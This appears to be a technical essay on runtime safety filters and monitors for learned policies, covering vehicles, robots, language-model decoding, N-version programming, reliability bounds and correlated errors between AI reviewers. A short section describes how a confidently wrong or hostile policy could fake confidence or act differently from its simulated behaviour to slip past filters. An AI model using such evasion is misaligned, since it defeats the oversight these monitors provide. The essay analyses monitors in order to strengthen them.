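One cause of false interventions is a disturbance bound that is too wide. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) tested a filter meant to keep small drones apart when satellite navigation becomes unreliable. With the most pessimistic assumption about position errors, the filter overrode every action even when the actual degradation was low, which disrupted what the policy had learned. Less pessimistic settings caused relatively few overrides. None of the settings measurably changed how often the drones came dangerously close or how near they got. A lack of safe options does not explain this result, because an action that met the safety constraint almost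 always existed. A tighter bound on the position error would address the needless overrides directly, with no knowledge of the policy.

Another cause of false interventions is an approximate safe set. The Q-learning filter uses a danger threshold above the theoretically correct value of zero to allow for learning errors, and raising the threshold makes the filter reject more safe actions. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) studied filters that judge danger from a compressed description of camera images. If the compression gives a safe and an unsafe situation nearly the same description, the filter must reject both or accept both. A separately trained safety encoder, which gave such situations more distinct descriptions, led to fewer refusals of safe actions. With this encoder, the filtered planner reached as many goals as it did with no filter or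 with a reference filter that read the true positions from the simulator. It touched the walls more often than with the other filters, and the study used only one environment and one world model. Still, the improvement came from a better description of the world, without any new information about the planner.

Crude fallbacks also cause false interventions, and knowing the policy can help prevent them. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) compare filters that certify an action by simulating what would happen if the fallback took over. They point out that such filters often test whether the fallback would be safe even when the policy's own course would be. Suppose a car 26 metres behind the lorry is changing into a free lane, and the only fallback is to brake in a straight line. After one more step, straight braking would no longer avoid the lorry. *Model predictive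 shielding*, which simulates one step of the policy followed by the fallback, therefore overrides the lane change. A filter called *gatekeeper* simulates the policy for longer before switching to the fallback. In that simulation the car reaches the free lane and can brake there, so gatekeeper does not intervene.

Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper lets the policy act in every state where model predictive shielding does, and possibly in more, while keeping its safety guarantee. This is because gatekeeper searches over many switching times, including the single one that shielding uses. But a blind filter with a second fallback, "change lanes and then brake", would also have allowed the manoeuvre. Hsu and colleagues note that model predictive shielding becomes the exact filter if it has the maximal safe set and an optimal fallback. Gatekeeper would then have no advantage, so simulating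 the policy is a substitute for a better fallback.

*Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. Its filter simulates a library of fallbacks in parallel and includes the policy itself as one entry, so simulating the policy can provide evidence that it is safe. In a simulated highway test, the friction coefficient fell from 1.0 to 0.25 on a patch of black ice with one or two obstacles on it. The library contained braking, a lane change in each direction and the policy. A trial counted as a failure if the car crashed or reached a state with no admissible action left. Over 100 trials at 10 m/s, filters whose only fallback was braking failed in 62% to 78%, the best filter with a single fallback failed in 14%, and the library filter failed in none. A crude fallback can therefore cause misses as well as false interventions. The experiments compare whole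 libraries, so they do not show how much the policy's own entry contributed.

### Small corrections that lead to larger ones

Many filters in robotics use a *control barrier function*, a function h(x) that measures the system's safety margin and is never negative in the safe set. At each step, the filter carries out the action closest to the policy's proposal that satisfies

h(xₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − γ) h(xₜ),

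where γ is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. In words, a single step may use up at most the fraction γ of the remaining margin. For the car on a dry road, let h be the distance to the lorry minus the 25 metres needed to stop. Holding speed uses two metres of margin per step. With γ = 1, the filter first objects at 27 metres, like the exact filter. With γ = 0.55 it objects at about 28.6 metres, and with γ = 0.08 at 50 metres, almost as early as the wet-road filter. A smaller γ is thus more conservative, though the first corrections are mild.

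Choosing the smallest correction at every step does not minimise the total. A drone that flies straight at an obstacle and yields as little as possible may need a long series of ever larger corrections, where one early nudge would have been enough. Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, train a network W to estimate how much correction a particular policy will still need from each state. If κ(x) is the policy's action, their filter prefers actions u for which

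W(xₖ₊₁) − W(xₖ) + ‖u − κ(xₖ)‖² ≤ η,

where η is a small tolerance. A correction now is acceptable if it reduces the expected future corrections by about as much. The filter may break this rule at a cost, but it may never break the barrier condition.

In simulated flights past two spherical obstacles, this filter roughly halved the average total correction over 100 starting points not used in training. It sometimes corrects an action that a standard filter would pass, which counts as an extra false intervention, but it changes the policy's actions less overall. The number of false interventions can therefore be a misleading measure of how much a filter interferes with the policy. The filter uses knowledge of the policy, because W describes one fixed controller, but its safety proof does not depend on W being accurate. Replacing the controller may make the corrections larger, but the proof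 still holds.

The size of a correction is also a poor predictor of how well the policy can cope with it. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* studied diffusion policies, neural networks that learn from human demonstrations and output a short sequence of future actions. Because the demonstrations contain no overrides, the policy struggled to recover from the positions it was left in by a barrier-function filter's sideways corrections.

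The paper's *path-consistent* filter turns the planned sequence into a smooth path and only changes how fast the arm moves along it. Before each short step, the filter calculates everywhere the robot and the person could be and checks whether the robot could still stop in time on the same path. If not, it carries out the last stopping motion that passed the check. The researchers also gave the policy camera images and joint angles but no direct measurement of speed, so that slowing down would not itself make the policy's inputs unfamiliar.

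On three simulated tasks, the policy succeeded in 4% of attempts on average with the barrier-function filter and in 69% to 72% with the path-consistent one. With the same motion controller and no filter, it succeeded in 70%. In a real sorting task beside a person, it succeeded in 43% of attempts with the barrier-function filter and 80% with the path-consistent one. The paper's overall figure of 51% higher task success is in percentage points. Across all the real tasks, the policy succeeded about 80% of the time with or without the path-consistent filter, but without it the robot violated a safety constraint in 56% of time steps.

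The filter also performed better when it knew the planned path. When it had to plan from one action at a time, average success in simulation fell from 72% to 44% in the mode that permits gentle contact. Part of that drop comes from jerkier or slower motion, so it does not measure the value of the information alone. The method also suits moving obstacles better than fixed ones. A person's hand will eventually leave the robot's path, but a box may not, and the robot would then wait until it received a new plan.

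### Adjusting strictness to the policy's confidence

Borquez and Fisac use knowledge of the policy to decide how strict the filter should be at each moment. They begin with a base filter whose monitor measures a margin, such as the distance that would be left if the car started braking now. One filter is *at least as conservative* as another if the action it carries out always leaves at least as much margin, whatever the policy proposes. A *graded family* is a set of filters ordered from least to most conservative, all of which satisfy the filter condition for the base monitor. For the car, a designer could create such a family by making each successive filter brake harder, brake sooner or mix more of the fallback into the policy's command.

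A second monitor gives the policy a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a schedule uses the score to choose a filter, with lower scores selecting stricter filters. Inside the operating domain, any schedule preserves the safety guarantee, even one that chooses filters at random. Whenever the fallback would pass the base monitor's check, every filter in the family carries out an action that also passes it, which is all the any-policy proof requires at each step.

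Inside the domain, then, confidence affects only performance. Outside it, the strict filters' extra margin may prevent a crash, but nothing guarantees this. Borquez and Fisac's hypothesis is that the adjustable filter performs as well as its most lenient member inside the domain and is as safe as its strictest member outside. They state two conditions:

- The policy is more likely to act unsafely where its confidence is low.
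- Outside the domain, confidence is low wherever the filter's monitor is invalid, either because the policy finds those states unfamiliar or because the monitor's errors lead the system into unfamiliar states.

In their racing simulation, the policy had trained on five tracks with only gentle left-hand corners of at most 85 degrees. The test tracks had corners of up to 135 degrees and included right turns. The confidence score came from an autoencoder, a network that compresses the policy's observations and reconstructs them. It reconstructs unfamiliar observations poorly, which lowers the score. The barrier-function filters could fall back on braking with the wheels straight, at full left or at full right. The adjustable filter varied γ from 0.08 at no confidence to 0.55 at full confidence. For the laps with reduced grip, the researchers lowered the friction coefficient from 1.05 to 0.6.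 Each entry below covers 60 laps.

| Filter | Crashes, normal grip | Lap time, normal grip | Crashes, reduced grip | Lap time, reduced grip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 23.6 s | 60 | none finished |
| Strict (γ = 0.08) | 0 | 31.4 s | 0 | 31.3 s |
| Lenient (γ = 0.55) | 0 | 30.4 s | 10 | 31.9 s |
| Adjusted to confidence | 0 | 30.2 s | 0 | 30.8 s |

On the slippery track, the lenient filter also ran out of time on two laps. The results fit the hypothesis, but the adjustable filter was only 1.2 seconds a lap faster than the strict one with normal grip and half a second faster with reduced grip. It was still more than six seconds slower than the unfiltered policy on the laps that policy completed. The comparison is rough because those laps may have been on the easier tracks, but it suggests that most of the lost time did not come from the setting that confidence controls. A plausible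 cause is that the filter had only three simple braking manoeuvres to fall back on.

These results come from one simulator and one policy, and Borquez and Fisac call them preliminary. The autoencoder received only distance scans, which contain no information about friction, so the second condition held only because of the coincidence at the sharp corners. On a slippery straight that looked like the training tracks, confidence would stay high and the filter would stay lenient.

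### Predicting what this policy will do

Asking whether any policy could stay safe is not much use for a language model's answers, because almost any half-written answer can still end harmlessly if the model stops or changes the subject. A filter that waited until no safe ending existed would act only when the harmful content was nearly complete. In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) therefore use the probability that this particular model's finished answer will be safe, given the prompt and the text so far. They call this probability the *value* V. If the next token, a word or part of a word, would bring V below a threshold c, the filter rejects it and the model draws another.

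They call an intervention unnecessary if the model's answer would have been safe without it, and they prove an upper bound on how often this happens. If a share p of the model's answers to a prompt are safe, the filter disturbs at most

(c / (1 − c)) × ((1 − p) / p)

of those safe answers. A short argument shows why. Let q be the share of all answers whose value falls below c at some point. Fewer than c of these end safely, so at most cq of all answers are both flagged and safe. At most 1 − q of all answers are safe without ever being flagged. Therefore p ≤ cq + 1 − q, which means that q is at most (1 − p)/(1 − c). Multiplying this by c and dividing by p gives the bound. If 90% of answers are safe and c is 0.2, the filter disturbs at most 2.8% of the safe ones.

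The proof requires the true value, which nobody has, so Einbinder and colleagues estimate it with a probe on the model's internal activations. They then set the threshold using a separate collection of safe answers. The measured rate of unnecessary interventions closely followed the chosen target. In one test, the share of answers that a judge model rated harmless rose from 84% to 93.5%, but the filter was set to allow interventions in up to 45% of safe answers. Redrawing a token is far less disruptive than blocking a whole answer, so this rate would be much harder to accept in a filter that blocks commands.

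Unlike the car filter's proof, this bound limits false interventions, but it also allows misses, which that proof rules out. Even with the true value, the filter only ensures that each answer is safe with probability at least c. The value is also specific to one model, so a new model needs a new probe and threshold.

### Policies that are confidently wrong or hostile

One objection is that a policy may be confident but wrong, or may deliberately appear trustworthy. How much this matters depends on how the filter uses its information about the policy.

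In Autenrieb and colleagues' filter, a wrong assumption about the policy can make corrections larger or badly timed, but the barrier condition still applies to every action. The path-consistent filter checks the planned path against the person's possible movements and then carries out that path itself, so a hostile policy cannot submit one path and follow another. But Gatekeeper's certificate covers only the policy's simulated behaviour, so it no longer applies if the live policy acts differently while it has control.

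Inside the operating domain, a policy that could fake full confidence would gain only the most lenient filter in Borquez and Fisac's family, which still prevents every failure covered by the proof. Outside the domain, faking confidence would remove the extra margin when the car might need it. This can also happen by accident. Suppose the lorry is standing on a wet stretch of a straight road that the policy has driven thousands of times. With full confidence, the filter lets the car hold its speed until it is less than 29 metres away, although the car now needs 50 metres to stop. The strict filter would have begun to slow it at 50 metres. A designer can limit this risk by making even the most lenient setting fairly cautious, but this would cause more false interventions for policies whose confidence is justified.

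Filters that use a prediction of the policy's behaviour in place of a safety check are the most exposed to errors in that prediction. If Einbinder and colleagues' probe wrongly predicts a safe ending, the filter accepts the token and misses the harm, because no separate check tests whether the answer is becoming harmful.

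## Independent design and independent failure

A separate check would catch some of the probe's errors, provided that it did not miss the same cases. Engineers often expect this of a monitor that a different team has built. Their argument has three steps:

1. Two teams build the policy and the monitor without sharing designs or code.
2. The teams' mistakes are therefore unrelated, so the policy and the monitor fail on unrelated cases.
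3. The chance that both fail on the same case is therefore the product of their failure rates.

Step 3 follows from step 2, because multiplying probabilities is correct for independent events. The weak point is the inference from step 1 to step 2. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that inference in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, when aircraft and railways were beginning to rely on it. The flap controls of the Airbus A310 ran two separately written programs. So did the railway signals around Gothenburg, Sweden, which turned red if the programs disagreed.

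### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. Knight and Leveson tested this approach with 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a version of an anti-missile program that decides from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone and were not allowed to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs. A program failed a test if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

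Individually, the programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of tests. If the programs had failed independently at the observed rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 tests. This happened in 1,255 tests, including two in which eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, but the result was about 100 standard deviations from the prediction, so they could have rejected it at a much higher level.

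Programs failed together more often than chance predicts even when their teams worked far apart. One Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one Irvine program 936 times. By chance alone, they would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times. About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's rounded numbers. Others forgot one of the two possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. The programmers also gave similar answers when Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem had been hardest.

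Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the originators of N-version programming, and three of his former students sharply criticized the experiment. They argued that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults before testing. Their own study of six versions had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson quote these objections and respond that none of the UCLA studies had tested for independence. They add that counting identical faults cannot test for it, because different faults in different parts of two programs can still cause both to fail on the same input. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later collected the same kind of data from 20 programs, written with a method close to UCLA's, and also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail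 independently.

Some of the criticism is fair. The programs were only a few hundred lines long, and students wrote them. But the UCLA programs were also small and written by students. Knight and Leveson had claimed only that independence failed for this one problem, not that extra versions were useless. A single version failed in about 700 tests per million on average, and a majority of three versions failed in about 40. That is a large improvement, but the figure would have been about one if the failures had been independent.

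### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They gave the original specification to five coding agents running 23 language models and asked for versions in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. They then ran those 48 programs on a million random inputs.

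| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted versions | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Tests with two or more failures, if independent | about 126 | about 115 |
| Tests with two or more failures, observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures per million tests, one version | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures per million tests, majority of three | about 40 | 131 |

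The agents' programs were better on average, and the number of shared failures was closer to the prediction, but voting helped them less, probably because many of them had the same bug. Within each of the three languages, programs shared failures on 419 tests, and the worst groups of three also failed 419 times. Of the 146 pairs of failing programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Programs by different agents shared failures in the same way.

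Most of these failures came from two of the specification's 15 conditions, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them, so the programs gave the wrong answer. The agents shared much of their training data, and some used related models, so similar mistakes are not surprising. Even so, 68% of all possible groups of three programs had no majority failure in a million tests, which is why Ron and colleagues still recommend the technique.

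### Why separate teams fail on the same cases

David Eckhardt and Larry Lee published an explanation in 1985, and Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later extended it to teams that use different methods. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, summarise the result. Let the *difficulty* θ(x) be the probability that a program from a given development process fails on case x. If two processes have difficulties θ₁ and θ₂ and average failure rates p₁ and p₂, then

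P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂).

The covariance is positive if the cases that are hard for one process tend to be hard for the other.

Suppose that 99% of cases are so easy that no program fails on them, and that every program has a one-in-ten chance of failing on each of the remaining hard cases. Each program then fails on one case in 1,000. If the two teams' errors on any given hard case are independent, both programs fail on it with probability 1/100, so they fail together on one case in 10,000 overall. That is a hundred times the one in a million obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates. The dependence comes entirely from the cases, since the teams never influenced each other. If one program has failed, the case must be hard, so the other program's chance of failing is one in ten rather than one in 1,000.

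A policy and its monitor can fail on the same inputs, as two versions of one program can, even though they do different jobs. *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) shows that the same kind of covariance appears in both arrangements, although engineers argue about N-version programming and accept monitors as obviously good practice. A cyclist half hidden by a parked van is hard to detect for both a driving network and a separately built braking monitor. A branch with a misleading name can fool both a coding agent and its reviewer, because neither has been told who uses it. Hiding the policy's reasoning from the monitor doesn't make either case easier.

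The covariance can also be negative, in which case the two fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Fog impairs a camera much more than radar, so a radar monitor may be most useful where a camera-based policy is weakest. Designers can aim for this by choosing different sensors and methods, whereas keeping two teams apart leaves it to chance. Separation can also reduce useful communication. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Boeing decided against writing diverse versions of the 777's software because the programmers would have had to talk less to the system engineers, and those conversations help to catch errors in the requirements.

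### A monitor simple enough to have no faults

Littlewood and Rushby found a valid way to multiply probabilities. Their work began with the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. The reactor has two protection systems, and either can shut it down. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. Its original target was to fail in no more than one in 10,000 of the situations that require a shutdown, and the regulator later accepted one in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired, does much less, and is simple enough that engineers might claim it has no design faults.

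They could not be certain of this, so Littlewood and Rushby call such a system "possibly perfect". Perfect here means only that it will never fail in the way that matters for safety, however long it runs. For a policy with a possibly perfect monitor, let p be the probability that the policy fails on a randomly chosen case, and let q be the probability that the monitor is imperfect. The argument is as follows:

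1. A dangerous action gets through only if the policy fails and the monitor misses it. A perfect monitor misses nothing, so the monitor must be imperfect.
2. An imperfect monitor might still catch the action. Assume pessimistically that it never does. The probability of a dangerous action getting through is then at most P(policy fails and monitor is imperfect).
3. Whether the monitor contains a fault is the same for every case. It therefore gives no information about whether the present case is one that the policy gets wrong, and the two events are independent once p and q are known.
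4. So P(a dangerous action gets through) ≤ p × q.

Step 3 would not work with the monitor's failure rate in place of q, because a monitor's failure on a particular case is evidence that the case is hard, while the existence of a fault somewhere in the monitor is not. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) compares the situation to drawing balls from two urns. One urn contains all the cases the system could meet, and the other contains all the monitors the development process could have produced. The draw from the first urn has no effect on the draw from the second.

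If the policy fails in one case out of 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that the monitor is imperfect (q = 0.01), the bound is 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵. Here q is the degree of doubt about the monitor's design, not the share of dangerous actions it misses. A monitor known to miss 1% of dangerous actions is certainly imperfect, so q is 1 and the bound is no better than the policy's own failure rate. The same is true of any language-model classifier with a known miss. A q of 1% might be reasonable for a few lines of code that refuse every write outside one folder.

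Estimating p and q requires different kinds of evidence. Engineers can estimate p by testing. If the true failure rate were one in 1,000, the chance of passing 4,600 representative tests in a row would be 0.999⁴⁶⁰⁰, or about 1%. Littlewood and colleagues therefore require 4,600 tests without a failure for 99% confidence that the rate is no worse than that. For one in 10,000, the requirement rises to 46,000 tests. Claiming a small q requires a simple design and, ideally, a computer-checked mathematical proof, and a single failure in testing invalidates the claim. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of q between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible but admit that nobody has much experience assigning them.

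Even long testing can't easily show that a monitor is perfect, because one that fails once in ten million cases would probably pass the same tests. Zhao and colleagues therefore require only that the monitor be "quasi-perfect", with a failure rate below some tiny number ε. This looser requirement adds at most ε to the bound. If a reactor needs about two emergency shutdowns a year for 50 years, an ε of one in 10,000 already gives a 99% chance that the monitor never fails in that time.

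### Shared causes set a floor

The proof treats p and q as known, but in practice assessors have only beliefs about them, and those beliefs may depend on each other. If the policy fails in testing, an assessor may suspect that the engineers misunderstood the safety requirements, which would also be bad news for the monitor. The two may also share a sensor or a power supply. Littlewood and Rushby put all such worries into one number C, the probability of a common cause that defeats both, and assume that the system then always fails. The bound becomes

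P(a dangerous action gets through) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p × q.

With C = 10⁻⁵, p = 10⁻³ and q = 10⁻², the total is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, and shared causes account for half of it. If the engineers then improve the policy tenfold and the monitor a hundredfold, p and q both become 10⁻⁴. Their product falls from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁸, but the total only falls to about 10⁻⁵. Nearly all of that is C, so further work on either component would barely reduce it. Guidance for British nuclear plants recommends that assessors never claim a common-cause probability below 10⁻⁵, so this limit can apply however good the components are.

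A different approach by Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo avoids the single number C. An assessor who is 95% confident that p is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that q is below 10⁻⁴ can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure rate is below 10⁻⁸, however the two beliefs are related. This bound is much lower than the bound on p or q, but the guaranteed confidence in it is also lower, because the doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%.

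A design can introduce a shared cause of failure, as happened on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Two of its four engines stopped over Europe because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one the system judged healthier was in charge. That computer gave the right commands, but a fault stopped it from sending them to the pumps. A separate device measured the fuel levels and produced a low-fuel warning, but the flight warning computer ignored this device unless both control computers had failed, and by its criteria one was still healthy. The crew declared an emergency and landed in Amsterdam.

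Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers suppressed the warning to avoid false alarms, since a working control computer has more sensor data than the separate device. In effect, this made an independent monitor policy-aware, because its warning was suppressed whenever the controller appeared healthy. The controller was then wrongly treated as healthy, which disabled both the pumps and the warning. The investigators recommended letting the separate device raise the alarm in all circumstances. Littlewood and Rushby also propose that it check how the fuel is distributed between the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier and seems unlikely to cause false alarms. With this better measurement of the aircraft, there would have been no reason to make the warning depend on the controller's health.

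### The price of false alarms

Littlewood and Rushby price misses and false alarms together in a formula for a policy that runs continuously under a monitor:

risk per hour ≤ c₁(M₁ + F × q₁) + c₂(M₂ + A × q₂).

The first half covers misses. The loss from each miss is c₁, F is the rate at which the policy fails dangerously, q₁ is the probability that the monitor has a fault that could cause misses, and M₁ is the rate of misses from mechanisms that the policy and monitor share. The second half covers false alarms. The loss from each false alarm is c₂, q₂ is the probability that the monitor has a fault that could cause false alarms, A is the rate of false alarms if it has that fault, and M₂ is the rate of false alarms from shared mechanisms.

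Suppose a policy fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, q₁ and q₂ are both 1%, and shared mechanisms cause one miss in a million hours and no false alarms. Misses then occur at a rate of 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, about a fiftieth of the accident rate without the monitor. If a faulty monitor would raise a false alarm every ten hours, the expected false alarm rate is 0.1 × 10⁻² = 10⁻³ per hour, 500 times the miss rate. The monitor is worth having only if a false alarm does less than about a tenth as much harm as an accident. This condition is easy to meet when the alarm puts a warning on a pilot's screen, and much harder to meet when it takes over the controls.

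In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover an Airbus A300 from a series of stalls when a monitor detected that the aircraft seemed to be rolling at more than 40 degrees per second. The roll was real, but the monitor's designers had considered such a rate physically implausible and had treated it as a sign of faulty data. The monitor therefore reset part of the electronics, and the main instrument displays went blank for a while. The monitor did what its specification required, so proving that it met that specification would not have helped. The formula measures faults relative to a chosen property, and designers have to judge separately how well that property matches the danger.

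### A better driver in a less safe car

A monitor that certainly has faults needs a different calculation. The natural one is to measure the monitor's coverage in tests, then multiply the policy's rate of dangerous actions by the share the monitor misses. If engineers later improve the policy, they might expect to reuse the old coverage figure and measure only the new policy's rate of dangerous actions.

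Popov and Strigini show why this is unsafe. Because coverage depends on the policy as well as the monitor, a new policy can in principle change it to any value from zero to one. Suppose a driving policy creates 100 dangerous situations per million kilometres, and the monitor handles 90 of them. An update removes 80 of those 90 but adds five new ones that the monitor cannot handle. The policy now creates only 25 dangerous situations, but accidents rise from 10 to 15. Coverage has fallen from 90% to 40%, although the monitor is unchanged. Only an update that fixes old failures without adding new ones is certain not to make the whole system worse. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off in debugging, which makes each version more reliable but may make the versions' failures less diverse.

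Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, looked for this effect in a simulated car. They saved a neural network policy at five stages of its training, C1 to C5, and had each version drive 2,400 scenarios with different routes and traffic. The monitor was ordinary software that braked if the car was too close to an obstacle for its speed. It used a laser scanner that the policy did not have, and it stayed the same throughout. The researchers first recorded each drive without the monitor. If the drive ended in a crash, they replayed it and let the monitor brake in the last two seconds.

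The table compares C2 with C5, the two versions that crashed least without the monitor.

| Traffic | Crashes per km, no monitor (C2 → C5) | Coverage (C2 → C5) | Crashes per km, with monitor (C2 → C5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
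| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |
| Average | 0.60 → 0.42 | 74.5% → 57.8% | 0.154 → 0.174 |

In all four kinds of traffic, training made the policy safer on its own but made the car with its monitor less safe. It had mostly removed crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway. If an engineer had measured the monitor's coverage with C2 and assumed it still held for C5, they would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, which is 39% too low.

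The monitor still helped every version, and C5 with the monitor was safer than C1 with it, so training did not steadily make the car worse. The policies were also very immature. Even the best one crashed about once every three and a half kilometres in normal traffic. Terrosi and colleagues offer the result as proof that the effect can happen and make no claim about how common it is. Their set-up favoured the monitor in one respect, because the monitor could only prevent crashes, whereas on a real road needless braking can cause a collision from behind.

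### What test results say about the next policy

This monitor was blind to the policy and had its own sensor and a different kind of software, but its coverage still depended on the policy. This is consistent with the earlier result that a blind filter's certificate stays valid when the policy changes. A valid filter stops every failure that its proof covers, so its coverage of those failures is 100% whatever mix of them the policy produces. If a filter misses some dangerous actions, its coverage depends on how often the policy produces those actions.

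The "possibly perfect" bound also still applies when the policy changes. Engineers need to re-estimate p and re-examine the shared causes, but they can keep q because it describes only the monitor. The bound assumes that an imperfect monitor catches none of the policy's failures, so it doesn't depend on how many the monitor would actually catch, which could change with the policy.

Blindness also helps test results for individual cases carry over to new policies. If a blind filter with fixed rules blocks a command in one situation, it will block the same command in that situation from any other policy, whereas a filter that also reads the policy's reasoning might not. Engineers can therefore reuse the results for each type of danger and recalculate the average for the new policy's mix of dangers. Suppose a classifier stops 95% of careless deletions and 40% of data thefts. If nine-tenths of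 a coding agent's dangerous actions are careless deletions and one-tenth are thefts, the classifier stops 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5% of them. For a new agent that produces equal numbers of each, it stops 67.5%.

This calculation requires information about what the new policy does wrong, even if the filter never receives that information. The weights must be shares of the policy's dangerous actions. Popov and Strigini warn that weighting by how often each type of situation arises gives the wrong answer, which can be too high or too low. The rates within each type may also change, for instance if the new agent's thefts are better disguised.

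Artificial failures may not represent real ones. Popov and Strigini accept them for computer faults caused by cosmic rays, because a stronger beam of radiation in a laboratory can produce the same mixture of faults in less time. They see no such reason to trust deliberately inserted software bugs, which may be nothing like a product's real bugs. Similarly, Anthropic measured a 7% miss rate on synthetic attacks, but the rate for a future agent's own mistakes could be higher or lower.

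Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers have to test the policy and the monitor together after every change to the policy, which is far more work than testing them separately. To show with 99% confidence that the system meets even a modest target of one failure in 1,000 cases, engineers would have to run about 4,600 representative cases without a failure. A company that replaces its coding agent's model every month would have to repeat this testing each time.

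## Shared errors when AI models check other AI models

A company that can't do that much joint testing might instead pair its coding agent with a reviewer from another developer, assuming that the two will make different mistakes. Measurements of how often language models share mistakes offer only limited support for this assumption. How accurate the reviewer is usually matters more than who built it.

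### How often two models accept the same false claim

Suppose two models judge claims such as "nobody else uses this branch". Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that the first and second model wrongly accept. Let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the models always accept the same false claims. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share of false claims that both models accept as

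p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance. In the second term, √(p(1 − p)) is the standard deviation of one model's errors, which is 0.3 for an error rate of 10%. Multiplying the two models' standard deviations by ρ gives the covariance of their errors. The failures of separately built programs also covary when some cases are harder than others, so the programs fail together more often than chance predicts.

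| Error rates | ρ | Overlap by chance | Overlap from correlation | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | 0 | 1.0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 10% and 10% | 0.3 | 1.0% | 2.7% | 3.7% |
| 10% and 10% | 0.2 | 1.0% | 1.8% | 2.8% |
| 10% and 5% | 0.3 | 0.5% | 2.0% | 2.5% |

Suppose the first model is a coding agent that proposes a dangerous command when it accepts a false claim about the command's effects, and the second model is its filter. If each model accepts 10% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.3, the filter misses 37% of the dangerous commands the agent proposes. Its coverage is therefore 63%, compared with 90% if the errors were independent.

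In this example, halving one model's error rate helps slightly more than cutting the correlation by a third. The last row assumes that ρ stays at 0.3 when the second model improves, which may not hold. But improving one model limits shared errors in a way that choosing a different developer doesn't, because two models can't share more errors than the more accurate one makes. If one model accepts 5% of false claims, at most 5% can get past both, however strong the correlation.

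### More capable models share more of their mistakes

Two papers from 2025 first showed that capable models tend to make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy would predict, and found that the overlap grew with capability. Models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the questions.

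Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. The 60% figure can't be used as ρ in the formula because it leaves out questions that only one of the models got wrong.

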